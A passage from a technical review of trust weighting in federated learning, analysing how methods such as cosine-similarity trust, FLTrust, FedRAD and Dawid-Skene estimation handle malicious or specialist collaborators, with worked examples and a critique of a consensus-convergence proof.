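The running example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose again that every model, including the bad collaborator's, fits its pseudo-label exactly. After one round, the first sound collaborator predicts (0.70, 0.14, 0.16) and the bad one predicts (0.15, 0.03, 0.81). The bad one still predicts the wrong class with high confidence, but its similarity to the first has risen from 0.136 to 0.396. If the first collaborator updates its weights, its trust in the bad one rises from 0.064 to 0.165, and its next pseudo-label is (0.61, 0.12, 0.26) instead of the (0.67, 0.13, 0.20)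 it would get with fixed weights.

Fan and colleagues prove that the updated weights become equal as the predictions converge under idealised conditions. These conditions include models flexible enough to fit all their training labels. The paper presents equal weights as a safeguard, because no collaborator can then have an outsized say in the labels. But equal weights also give a collaborator that earned little trust at the start as much influence as the others.

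In the experiments with flipped labels, updated trust nevertheless did better than fixed trust, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on Fed-ISIC. One likely reason is that the models kept improving after the fifth round, so later comparisons used better predictions. The collaborators' own labelled data also kept correcting the models, which the example above leaves out. When all the labels were correct, updating helped by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but hurt by 1.1 on each of the other two datasets. The case for updating therefore rests on fairly small gains with flipped labels.

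### Bad collaborators always keep some weight

A trust weight from this formula can be small, but it is normally above zero. Probabilities are never negative, so the cosine of two soft labels can't be negative either. It is zero only if no class has a positive probability in both labels, and networks usually give every class some probability. The consensus theorem of Fan and colleagues assumes that all weights are positive, so giving a collaborator zero weight would break one of its conditions.

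A collaborator that knows nothing can still receive substantial weight. If it gives all C classes the same probability, its similarity to a prediction that is certain of one class is 1/√C, which is 0.58 for three classes, 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. In a group of ten with ten classes, if four members are certain and agree while the other six know nothing, each of the four would give the six a combined weight of 32%, compared with 60% under plain averaging.

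A flat prediction differs less from the truster's own when the truster is less certain. If the third collaborator in the running example predicted (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead of (0, 0, 1), its similarity to the first would be 0.786 and its weight 0.28, not far below the ⅓ it would get under equal weighting. A flat prediction adds the same amount to every class, so it can't change the winner by itself. But it shrinks the winner's lead, so a malicious collaborator needs less weight to overturn the label.

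A bad collaborator can also overcome a small trust weight by joining under several false identities, because their weights add up. If the bad collaborator in the running example joined under ten names instead of one, the wrong class would win even in the first collaborator's pseudo-label.

Averaging over the shared set can mask errors on a few examples. Suppose ten collaborators agree perfectly, except that one gives completely different answers on a single class, which makes up a tenth of the shared set. If the truster is equally confident everywhere, that collaborator's score is 0.9 and its weight is 0.9/9.9, or about 0.091. It keeps about nine tenths of an equal share, even on the class it gets wrong.

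### An honest specialist can look like a bad collaborator

The formula measures difference, and a collaborator can differ from the rest because it has learned something they haven't. Suppose three hospitals label a photograph of a melanoma, with the classes ordered mole, wart, melanoma. Two general hospitals have hardly any melanomas in their data and predict (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). A specialist clinic recognises the melanoma and predicts (0, 0, 1), the same soft label that the bad collaborator sent in the running example.

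The first hospital's similarities are 1 with itself, 0.993 with the other general hospital and 0.331 with the clinic, which gives weights of 0.430, 0.427 and 0.142.

| | Mole | Wart | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Trust by agreement | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Plain averaging produces the correct diagnosis, but trust weighting does not. The two general hospitals favour "mole" over "melanoma" by about 0.275. To correct them, the clinic needs a weight of more than 0.275/1.275, or about 22%, by the same formula that gives the weight a malicious collaborator needs to change the winner. Plain averaging gives the clinic 33%, while weighting by agreement gives it only 14%.

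This result is for a single photograph, but the rest of the shared set also affects the clinic's weight. If melanomas are a tenth of the set and the clinic's similarity to the first hospital is 0.95 on everything else, its average similarity is 0.89 and its weight is about 0.31, which is enough to correct the label. If the clinic is a true specialist and predicts moles and warts poorly, with a similarity of 0.5 on them, its weight is about 0.20 and "mole" wins narrowly. A low weight would be fair for moles and warts but harmful for melanomas, and the formula gives the clinic the same weight for all three.

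Fan and colleagues chose a single weight deliberately. They assume that a collaborator that trusts another should do so even on examples where it is less sure of its own predictions. Trust based on familiar examples then carries over to unfamiliar ones, where a collaborator needs help. The assumption works for a model that is good or bad in general, such as one with flipped labels or a weak architecture, but fails for a model that is good only on some examples.

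The confidence factor gives the specialist some protection, provided that the others' predictions are uncertain on cases they handle poorly. Suppose that the first hospital's predictions have entropy 0.1 on a familiar photograph and 1.0 on the melanoma, and that the clinic's similarities on the two are 0.95 and 0.33. The factor raises the clinic's weight from 0.24 to 0.31, because the two disagree mainly on the melanoma, which counts less due to the hospital's higher entropy. If the hospital's model instead confidently classified the melanoma as a mole, the disagreement would count more and the clinic's weight would fall.

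Defences that treat unusual contributions as suspect have the same problem when a group shares parameters. *FLARE* (2025), which proposes a reputation system for federated learning, notes that such rules can penalise honest collaborators with unique or rare data, because their valid updates look like statistical anomalies. *Fed-Credit* (2024) compared several rules on handwritten digits, with no attackers and with the data divided unevenly. Plain averaging and several robust rules reached about 96% accuracy. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 85.3%, and Multi-Krum, which keeps a few, reached 93.1%. FLTrust, which scores each update by its cosine similarity to a trusted reference, reached 72.3%. These figures are for parameters and can't be carried over to soft labels, but they show that a defence can greatly reduce accuracy in a group where everyone is honest.

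One remedy is to give each collaborator a separate weight for every class. *CRAD* first filters collaborators by agreement, then weights the rest by how precisely it can estimate their accuracy on each class. The filter may still remove a specialist. *CALM* (2026) criticises such all-or-nothing decisions and uses graded agreement for each class instead. It also reduces the combined label's effect on training when collaborators disagree about an example. In tests on images and speech with very uneven data, this gave better accuracy than equal weights or hard filtering. Both methods have collaborators exchange whole models and test them on private labelled data, so a hospital with no melanoma cases still cannot check which collaborators recognise melanomas well.

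Kovalchuk and colleagues instead set a separate weight for each example, based on how familiar it is to the collaborator's own model. Each collaborator sends the server a statistical profile of its model's typical outputs, and the server gives the model's prediction less weight on examples whose outputs do not fit the profile. The clinic would then count for more on melanomas and the general hospitals for less. In their experiments, the method helped most when the collaborators' data differed greatly, and it matched plain averaging when the data were similar. But a malicious collaborator could send a false profile that makes every example look familiar.

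## Setting trust by labelled data, by the majority or by estimated accuracy

A collaborator that judges others by its own predictions will distrust both honest specialists and saboteurs. Even a few true labels would separate the two. When nobody has labels to spare, some methods compare each collaborator with the middle of the group or look for collaborators with similar data. Others estimate each collaborator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them.

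### A clean set held by a server

In FLTrust, a method by Cao and colleagues, a server labels about 100 examples itself and uses them to judge the collaborators. The group shares parameters, so the server compares updates, which are the changes a round of training makes to the parameters.

1. Each collaborator trains the shared model on its own data and sends its update gᵢ. The server trains the same model on its 100 examples and obtains an update g₀.
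2. The server gives each collaborator the score max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)), so an update that points away from the server's own scores zero.
3. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so nobody gains influence by sending enormous numbers.
4. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by score, and adds the result to the model.

Three collaborators with cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5 would get weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

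Cao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 collaborators, 20 of them malicious. FLTrust's error was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under attack, including one designed against FLTrust. With plain averaging, the error rose from 16% to 90% under the worst attack, and with the median of each parameter, it rose from 25% to 82%.

A hundred labelled examples are too few to train a good model, but they show roughly which way the parameters should move, which is enough for step 2. On handwritten digits, a model trained on those examples alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

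Because the standard comes from outside the group, the honest collaborators don't have to be a majority. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust did about as well with 60% of the collaborators malicious as plain averaging did without an attack. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the learned model and the best one that holds for any number of malicious collaborators. The bound depends on the clean set alone and grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of clean examples. With 270,000 parameters and 100 examples, that ratio is about 52, so the bound is probably too loose to be informative for a deep network. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which deep networks don't have.

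The clean set must resemble the task. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the clean set from a single class and measured the error on CIFAR-10.

| Share of the clean set from one class | Error without attack | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

At 80%, the other nine classes have about two examples each, and the method fails even when everyone is honest. Uneven data among the collaborators can cause a similar problem, because an honest collaborator whose data is mostly one class sends an update unlike the server's. This may be why FLTrust did so poorly in the *Fed-Credit* comparison, where everyone was honest.

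A group that exchanges soft labels could also use a clean set, but step 2 would have to change. The cosine of two soft labels is never negative, so the cut-off at zero would exclude hardly anyone. A natural replacement is to score each collaborator by how far its accuracy on the clean set exceeds chance.

### Labelled data held by the collaborators

Without a server, the labels have to come from the collaborators. Farina (2019), in *Collective Learning*, has each one set aside part of its labelled data and measure its own accuracy aⱼ on it. The others then weight its predictions on the shared set by

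wⱼ = exp(γaⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γaₖ),

where γ (gamma) sets how much accuracy matters. Suppose three collaborators have accuracies of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. With γ at zero they have equal weight. With γ at 1 the weakest gets 0.25, and with γ at 10 it gets 0.009.

The weakness is that each collaborator reports its own accuracy. If the third one falsely reports an accuracy of 1.0, its weight jumps from 0.009 to 0.79 with γ at 10. An honest score can also mislead, because a collaborator whose data contain a single class can reach 100% by always predicting that class. Farina recommends that the validation sets be about equally informative, or that the group use a common one where it can. He tested the method on image classification and left its theory to later work. Fan and colleagues add that the method is suitable only when the shared set resembles the collaborators' combined data, since the scores don't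 measure accuracy on other kinds of data.

Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-time collective prediction*, let each collaborator test the others instead. Their method combines finished models without further training, and it predicts numbers, not classes. For a new example x, collaborator *i* finds the few labelled examples in its own data that are most similar to x. It obtains every model's predictions for them and calculates each model's mean squared error, MSEᵢⱼ. The trust weight is proportional to the inverse of that error:

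wᵢⱼ = (1/MSEᵢⱼ) / Σₖ (1/MSEᵢₖ).

The collaborators then repeatedly average their predictions for x using these weights until they agree. They calculate new weights for every example, so a specialist can have a lot of influence in its own field and little outside it.

Weights proportional to the inverse of each model's mean squared error are best when the models' errors are independent and average zero. Two such models with mean squared errors of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined error is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. A plain average has an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the better model alone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that with enough data the group's weights approach these ideal weights separately at each point.

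In experiments, the method had a lower error than plain averaging on all 15 combinations of dataset and model. On cpusmall, a set of computer activity records, plain averaging with one type of linear model had an error 96% higher than the method's. Giving each model one fixed weight, based on its average error on extra labelled data, only reduced this to 90%, so nearly all of this gain came from setting weights for each example.

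The method reduces privacy, because a hospital that tests another hospital's model on its own patients must either send out the patients' images or obtain access to the model. Each hospital also tests its own model on the examples that the model trained on. A network that has memorised those examples will show almost no error on them, so its owner will trust hardly anyone else. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming ever more data, and the experiments used fairly small models, but the problem would matter for the networks in Fan and colleagues' image experiments.

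A collaborator also cannot test others on kinds of cases it has no examples of. A general hospital with no examples of melanoma would judge the specialist clinic on the moles that look most like melanomas. Each collaborator sets its own row of weights, so a malicious one can give itself nearly all of its trust. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest removing one collaborator at a time and recomputing the prediction to see how much it depends on each one.

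### The middle of the group

*FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to weight models without labelled data. The collaborators send their models to a server, which runs them on a pool of unlabelled images. For each image and class, the server gives a point to the model with the median logit. If five models give a class logits of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 40, the model with 2.6 gets the point. A model's weight is its share of all the points, adjusted for the size of its dataset.

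The server uses these weights to average the models' parameters, then trains the averaged model on pseudo-labels made from the median logits. Sturluson and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 30 collaborators. In the attack shown below, ten of them had relabelled all their training images as zeros. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| | Similar data | Somewhat uneven data | Very uneven data |
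|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 5.2 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| FedRAD, no attack | 5.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Plain averaging, ten malicious | 17.3 | 74.9 | 38.1 |
| Median pseudo-labels without the weights, ten malicious | 8.3 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| FedRAD, ten malicious | 5.9 | 6.6 | 13.1 |

Most of the protection against this attack came from the median pseudo-labels, and the weights removed a further 2 to 4 points of error. The weights mattered far more when ten collaborators added random noise to their parameters. Without the weights, the noise ruined the averaged model before it trained on the pseudo-labels, and the error was at least 81%. The weights cut the error to between 5.4% and 12.6%, because a noisy model's logits are rarely in the middle.

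However, a collaborator can be right without having the middle logit. The specialist clinic's logit for melanoma would be the highest of the three hospitals', so it would earn no point for its correct diagnosis. An attacker that could see the honest logits might also place its own in the middle on most images, and so earn weight to use on the few whose labels it wanted to change. Sturluson and colleagues did not test such an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who compare attacks and defences in federated learning in *SoK*, complain that researchers usually evaluate defences in isolation and against few attacks.

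### Collaborators with similar data

*SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) chooses each collaborator's partners by the data they appear to hold. Each collaborator averages its model's logits over its own labelled examples of each class, which produces a ten-by-ten table when there are ten classes. The collaborators exchange compressed versions of these tables, and each learns only from a fixed number of others whose tables have the highest cosine similarity to its own.

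Wen and colleagues tested this with 100 collaborators on photographs of house numbers, using four existing distillation schemes and eight attacks. Accuracy rose in all four schemes under every attack, by an average of 3% to 29% depending on the attack. With 60% of the collaborators malicious, most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time by the end of training, though two succeeded more often than the rest. As with trust by agreement, each collaborator uses its own model as the standard, so the method does not strictly need an honest majority.

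Setting trust weights normally requires each collaborator to see the others' predictions, but here the collaborators set trust from the tables and send their predictions only in encoded pieces. The server can decode the weighted total but not the individual contributions.

But the published security analysis assumes that even malicious collaborators report their tables honestly. Without that assumption, an attacker could presumably compute its table with a clean model and then send poisoned predictions. Because the predictions are encoded, nobody could check them against the table. The method also steers each collaborator towards others with similar data, who are the least likely to have knowledge it lacks.

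### The best weights when accuracies are known

Researchers who study voting, and the combination of several classifiers into an ensemble, have long asked what the ideal weights would be. For a yes-or-no question, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) answered this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. If the voters err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a voter who is right with probability p should have the weight

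ln(p/(1 − p)).

This follows from the rules of probability. A voter with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no", so a "yes" from that voter multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9. If the votes are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Suppose three voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their ideal weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the expert wins even when both of the others disagree. The odds that the expert is right in that case are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. A simple majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. The ideal weights become 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135 when scaled to sum to one, like trust weights.

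Weighting by accuracy itself would give the expert too little weight here, because the other two learners' combined weight of 0.6 + 0.6 is more than the expert's 0.9. With Farina's formula, the expert outvotes them only when exp(0.3γ) is greater than 2, which requires γ above 2.3. The right γ depends on the accuracies, and the formula includes no rule for choosing it.

A voter with accuracy 0.1 gets a weight of −2.20. It is wrong so often that the opposite of its answer is as useful as the expert's answer. Because trust weights are never negative, the best they allow is ignoring such a voter.

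Allowing negative weights in an average is risky, though. When Cao and colleagues removed FLTrust's cut-off at zero, its error on digits rose from 5% to 28% with no attack and to 90% or more under every attack they tested. One likely cause is the division that makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.45 add up to 0.05, so dividing by the sum produces weights of 6, 4 and −9. Weighted voting avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the total. But an attacker who knows that its weight is negative can give correct answers, which the group will then count as votes against the correct label.

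### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Calculating the ideal weights requires knowing the labellers' accuracies. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate these accuracies from the labels alone. According to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013), they wanted to study why clinicians give different diagnoses from the same medical chart. Their method has since become a standard model for crowdsourcing, in which many people are paid to label the same examples.

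The model describes each labeller by a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives, for each p and q, the probability that the labeller answers q when the true label is p. The procedure alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating these tables.

1. For each example, take each class's share of the votes as a first guess at the probability that it is the true class.
2. For each labeller, count how often it gave each answer on examples of each class. An example that is 70% likely to be a mole counts as 0.7 of a mole. These counts give the confusion matrix, and the same probabilities show how common each class is.
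3. For each example and each possible true class, multiply the frequency of the class by the probability that every labeller would have answered as it did. Rescale the results to sum to one, which gives new probabilities for the true class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The three voters above illustrate the procedure. The example assumes that they answer very many yes-or-no questions, that both answers are equally common, and that each voter is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. The vote shares in step 1 lead to estimated accuracies of 0.72 for the expert and 0.70 for each of the others. When the other two outvote the expert, the first pass gives the expert only a 32% chance of being right. But the expert agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, and each pass adjusts the estimated accuracies a little further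 to fit this pattern. After about ten passes, the estimated chance that the expert is right exceeds 50%, and it settles at 80%, the correct value.

With three voters, the final answer also follows directly from how often each pair agrees. The expert agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. Write c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a voter who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. For independent voters, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their two c's. The three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so for the expert

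c² = (0.16 × 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64,

which means that c is either 0.8 or −0.8.

Accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 cannot be distinguished from accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 using the votes alone, because both sets produce exactly the same agreement rates. Starting from the majority vote selects the solution in which the majority usually does better than chance. If most voters are wrong more often than right, the procedure chooses the wrong solution and gets the labels backwards.

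The estimates also fail when voters copy one another. If the two weak voters always agree, their agreement rate is 100%, and the same calculation gives them an accuracy of 1 and the expert an accuracy of 0.58. A bad collaborator would get this advantage by joining under two names. Honest models with similar training data have it to a lesser degree, as do language models, which often make the same mistakes. Collaborators also stop being independent once they have trained on shared pseudo-labels, so a group using this method should probably estimate accuracies before its first joint round.

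Later work made the starting point more reliable. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) estimates the confusion matrices from how often different answers occur together before starting the alternation. It proves that the result is as accurate as any method can achieve, and in experiments this beat a random start. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that a single update after such a start can make the error shrink at the best possible rate. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) points out that one of these proofs requires every possible mistake to have some minimum probability, and another requires all classes to be equally common.

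Unlike a single trust weight, a confusion matrix can record that a model is good on moles and poor on melanomas, or that the true label is usually "1" when the model predicts "7". This makes even consistently flipped labels useful. But the estimates still start from the majority. If two general hospitals label nearly every melanoma a mole, the procedure may well count the specialist clinic's correct labels as mistakes.

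### Labellers who lie on purpose

In the Dawid-Skene model, a labeller makes mistakes at random with fixed probabilities, but a malicious labeller can choose which examples to mislabel. If it answers correctly 95% of the time and lies only on the examples it targets, its ideal weight by the formula of Nitzan and Paroush is 2.94, more than the expert's.

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) presents a method that penalises disagreement without assuming anything about how bad labellers choose their answers. In the simpler version, the labellers who gave the same answer to a disputed question share one penalty point. If nine say "yes" and one says "no", each of the nine gets 1/9 of a point and the one gets a whole point. The method then drops the labellers with the highest average penalties and combines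 the answers of the rest.

They prove that, under certain conditions, this identifies simple adversaries, such as those who give every example the same label. For adversaries who coordinate, they bound the number of examples that can end up with the wrong label. No method that uses only the votes can reduce this number to zero in general, because honest labellers look like the dissenters wherever adversaries outnumber them.

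With a few trusted labels, good items can be found even when most raters are unreliable. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar consider a crowd in which only a fraction α of the raters is reliable, possibly well below half, and the rest may collude in any way. A manager who can rate a few items personally wants to select nearly all of the good items while letting in at most a fraction ε of bad ones. If a fraction β of the items is good, it is enough for each rater to rate 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and for the manager to rate 1/(βε²), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

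Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. The manager's workload does not depend on the reliable fraction α either, so a less reliable crowd adds work only for the raters. Halving α multiplies their work by eight, and halving the tolerated fraction of bad items multiplies it by sixteen.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data* why so few trusted labels are enough. If a quarter of the labellers are honest, the other three quarters can form three rival groups of the same size, each with its own consistent set of labels. The votes alone cannot show which of the four groups is honest, but they can narrow the possibilities to a short list, whose length is roughly proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of honest labellers. The trusted labels are needed only to choose from that list. A rival set of labels that is wrong on 20% of the examples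 has about a 1% chance of matching 20 trusted labels chosen at random.

A rival that is wrong on only 1% of the examples is much harder to catch, because it has an 82% chance of matching all 20 labels in a trusted set of 20 and a 37% chance of matching all 100 in a set of 100. A few trusted labels therefore protect a group against collaborators that are generally inaccurate, but not against one that deliberately mislabels a handful of chosen examples.

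These theorems are about large crowds. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2018) shows that the honest fraction can be tiny if each labeller answers several questions, but its proof needs more than nʳ labellers when there are n questions and each labeller answers r of them. A group of ten hospitals, by contrast, has few labellers and thousands of examples that all of them label. The ten collaborators are already a short list, so the group doesn't need a clever way to find one. It can test each collaborator directly on the trusted labels.

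With 100 trusted labels, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This is small enough to detect a collaborator with flipped labels, but too large to rank two sound ones. With ten trusted examples of a single class, the standard error for that class is about 15 points, so identifying a specialist that is especially accurate on some classes takes many more labels than detecting a collaborator with flipped labels.

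The table sets out what each method uses to judge a collaborator, which labels it needs for this, and where it fails.

| Reference point | Proposed by | Labels needed for judging | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truster's own predictions | Fan and colleagues | None | The truster is confidently wrong; honest specialists lose weight |
| A server's clean set | Cao and colleagues | About 100, spread over all classes | The clean set is biased towards one class |
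| Each collaborator's score on its own data | Farina | A validation set for every collaborator | False scores, or scores from easy data |
| The truster's labelled examples closest to the new one | Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | The truster's own labelled data | The truster has no similar examples, or has memorised those it has |
| The middle of the group | Sturluson and colleagues | None | Bad collaborators are a majority or aim for the middle; specialists lose weight |
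| Similar average logits for each class | Wen and colleagues | Each collaborator's own labelled data | False tables; little help from collaborators with different data |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | Dawid and Skene | None | Copies and shared mistakes; a majority worse than chance |
| A large crowd's ratings, checked against a few trusted ones | Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar | A number that does not grow with the crowd | Lies about a few chosen examples |

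## What the consensus guarantee promises and what it requires

A trust weight applies to a single round, but its effect on the final labels depends on all the rounds together. Fan and colleagues show theoretically that the collaborators reach consensus over these rounds and that, under certain conditions, a low-quality collaborator has the least influence on it.

### Repeated averaging and influence

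Both results build on a model that is much older than federated learning. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, described a group of people who repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's opinions. Let Ψ(t) be the list of all collaborators' predictions for a shared example after round t, and let W be the trust matrix. If the weights stay fixed, then

Ψ(t) = WΨ(t − 1), and therefore Ψ(t) = WᵗΨ(0).

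Multiplying W by itself gives the trust that passes through intermediaries. The entry for *i* and *j* in W² is the trust *i* gives *k* times the trust *k* gives *j*, summed over every collaborator *k*. If the rows of Wᵗ become identical as t grows, everyone ends with the same weights on the initial predictions. These weights are the collaborators' *influences*, πⱼ, and the consensus is Σⱼ πⱼŷⱼ(0). According to *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (2011), DeGroot's averaging leads to consensus from every starting point exactly when the rows become identical in this way.

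The influences sum to one and satisfy

πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢwᵢⱼ,

so trust counts for more when it comes from an influential collaborator. The sum includes the trust that *j* gives itself, and this can matter a great deal. In the running example, the two sound collaborators give the bad one trust weights of only 0.064 and 0.058, but the bad one gives itself 0.794. If all three keep these weights and fit their pseudo-labels exactly, their influences are 0.387, 0.384 and 0.229. The bad collaborator ends up with 23% of the influence because its own prediction changes slowly, while the sound ones absorb a little of it in every round.

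There is a quick way to check this. Cosine similarity is mutual, so with one shared example each collaborator's influence is proportional to the sum of its similarities to everyone, itself included. The sums are 2.124, 2.111 and 1.259, and the last is 22.9% of the total. (With several examples, the confidence factor makes the scores unequal in the two directions, and the shortcut fails.)

The table shows how far the correct class leads the bad collaborator's class in the first collaborator's pseudo-label after one round, and how far it leads at consensus. Without the bad collaborator, the lead at consensus would be about 0.65.

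| Weights | Influence of the bad collaborator | Lead after one round | Lead at consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 33% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Updated trust | 28% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Fixed trust | 23% | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Most of the protection from the first round is gone by the time the group agrees. These figures don't include the correcting effect of the collaborators' own labels, which would preserve some of that protection.

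The same process can help an honest specialist. The clinic that recognised a melanoma had a weight of 14% in the first general hospital's pseudo-label, too little to correct it. With fixed trust, its influence on the consensus is 26%, and the clinic's correct diagnosis ranks first in the final label, with 41% for melanoma and 35% for mole.

### The convergence theorem

Fan and colleagues let the weights change from round to round, so that

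Ψ(t) = W(t)W(t − 1)…W(1)Ψ(0).

Their theorem states that the collaborators' predictions on the shared set converge to the same values as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It has three premises:

- Each collaborator's data follow the same relation between examples and labels as the target task. A given photograph has the same chance of showing a melanoma whichever hospital took it.
- Every model is flexible enough to fit all its training data without error.
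- In every round, all trust weights are positive and each row of the trust matrix sums to one.

Under the theorem's first two premises, training reduces to averaging. If a model can fit its own labels and its pseudo-labels at once, its new predictions on the shared set are exactly the pseudo-labels. A collaborator's private labels then affect the consensus only through its initial predictions and the trust weights. The theorem therefore describes a group in which private labels no longer correct bad pseudo-labels, although Fan and colleagues rely on that correction to stop honest collaborators from accepting a harmful consensus.

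Real training can take longer to reach agreement than exact averaging would. In the version of the toy regression problem with only the three flexible models and all trust weights fixed at one third, exact averaging would have produced agreement after one round, because all three models would have trained on the same pseudo-labels. Fan and colleagues report agreement only from about round 20. Each model's curve had five adjustable coefficients and could not pass through all 50 of its collaborator's noisy points, so every fit was a compromise between private data and pseudo-labels. The models had different parameters even after they agreed, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees agreement only on the shared set.

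The first premise also excludes flipped labels, the main kind of bad data in the experiments, because a hospital that labels every mole a wart has data that contradict the target task. The premise may be stricter than necessary. The private and shared photographs are different images, so a very flexible network could memorise the wrong labels on its private images and still reproduce the pseudo-labels on the shared ones. But the theorem as stated covers only milder faults, such as too few examples or examples of the wrong kind.

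### Why positive weights are not enough

The third premise is too weak. The proof relies on a theorem from Wolfowitz's *Products of indecomposable, aperiodic, stochastic matrices* (1963). *Convergence of Linear and Non-Linear Versions of Vicsek's Model* (Hendrickx and Blondel) and *Perfect Sampling from the Limit of Deterministic Products of Stochastic Matrices* (Stenflo, 2008) both state that theorem for matrices drawn from a finite set. Fan and colleagues omit this condition when they restate the theorem. Collaborators that recompute their weights every round can produce a new matrix each time, so the matrices may not come from a finite set.

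A finite set of positive matrices has a smallest weight, and no round can go below it. An infinite set need not have one. Suppose two collaborators each give the other a weight of 1/(2(t + 1)²) in round t and keep the rest for themselves. All weights are positive and every row sums to one, so the third premise holds. Each round multiplies the difference between their predictions by

1 − 1/(t + 1)².

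After T rounds, the remaining share of the initial difference is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never falls below one half.

| Round | Weight given to the other | Share of the initial difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.031 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 50.5% |

If one collaborator initially gives a class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, their estimates approach 70% and 30%, so with two classes they never agree on which is more likely.

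Touri and Nedić (2011) explain in *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* that consensus from every starting point requires that, however a group is divided in two, the weights passing between the parts add up to infinity over all rounds. In the example, they add up to only about 0.645, so consensus is not guaranteed. Weights may still shrink if they do so slowly enough. Hendrickx and Blondel give an example with two members whose weights for each other fall roughly as 1/t. The sum of these weights is infinite, and the members converge.

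An infinite sum is necessary but not sufficient for consensus. For example, two members that give each other all their trust swap predictions every round and never agree. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes convergence under changing weights as a continuing challenge, for which researchers have found only sufficient conditions.

Stenflo proves a version that allows any number of different matrices. The group converges if the column minima of the trust matrix add up to at least some constant c > 0 in every round, where a column's minimum is the least trust that anyone gives that collaborator. After n rounds, each collaborator's weights on the initial predictions differ from the final influences by at most (1 − c)ⁿ, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The fixed trust matrix in the running example has column minima of 0.108,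 0.098 and 0.058, so c is 0.264 and the bound after ten rounds is about 0.05.

Fan and colleagues' trust formula meets Stenflo's condition if training is exact averaging and every initial prediction gives every class a nonzero probability.

1. For any two soft labels, multiply the probabilities for each class and add up the products. Let m be the smallest such sum between initial predictions on the same shared example. It is above zero because all the probabilities are.
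2. Every later prediction is a weighted average of initial ones, so the same sum for two later predictions is at least m. The length of a soft label is at most 1, so their cosine similarity is at least m too.
3. A collaborator's score for another is therefore at least m times its score for itself, with or without the confidence factor. None of its N scores is larger than its score for itself, so every trust weight is at least m/N.
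4. The N column minima add up to at least m, and Stenflo's theorem applies with c = m.

This closes the gap for weights based on cosine similarity, but not for positive weights in general. It also provides little information about speed, because over thousands of shared examples, two confident networks will probably disagree almost completely on at least one, which makes m tiny.

### A single low-quality collaborator

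Reaching consensus is only useful if the right collaborators shape it. Proposition 4 of Fan and colleagues concerns a group with exactly one low-quality collaborator, *b*. It keeps the theorem's premises and adds two conditions for every round before consensus:

- Every other collaborator gives *b* the lowest weight in its row.
- The column of trust given to *b*, including what *b* gives itself, has the lowest sum of all columns.

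Then *b* has the lowest influence on the consensus.

The four-collaborator example that illustrated the Metropolis chain also shows why the second condition is needed. It starts from this trust matrix:

| Who gives the trust | To the first | To the second | To the third | To the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
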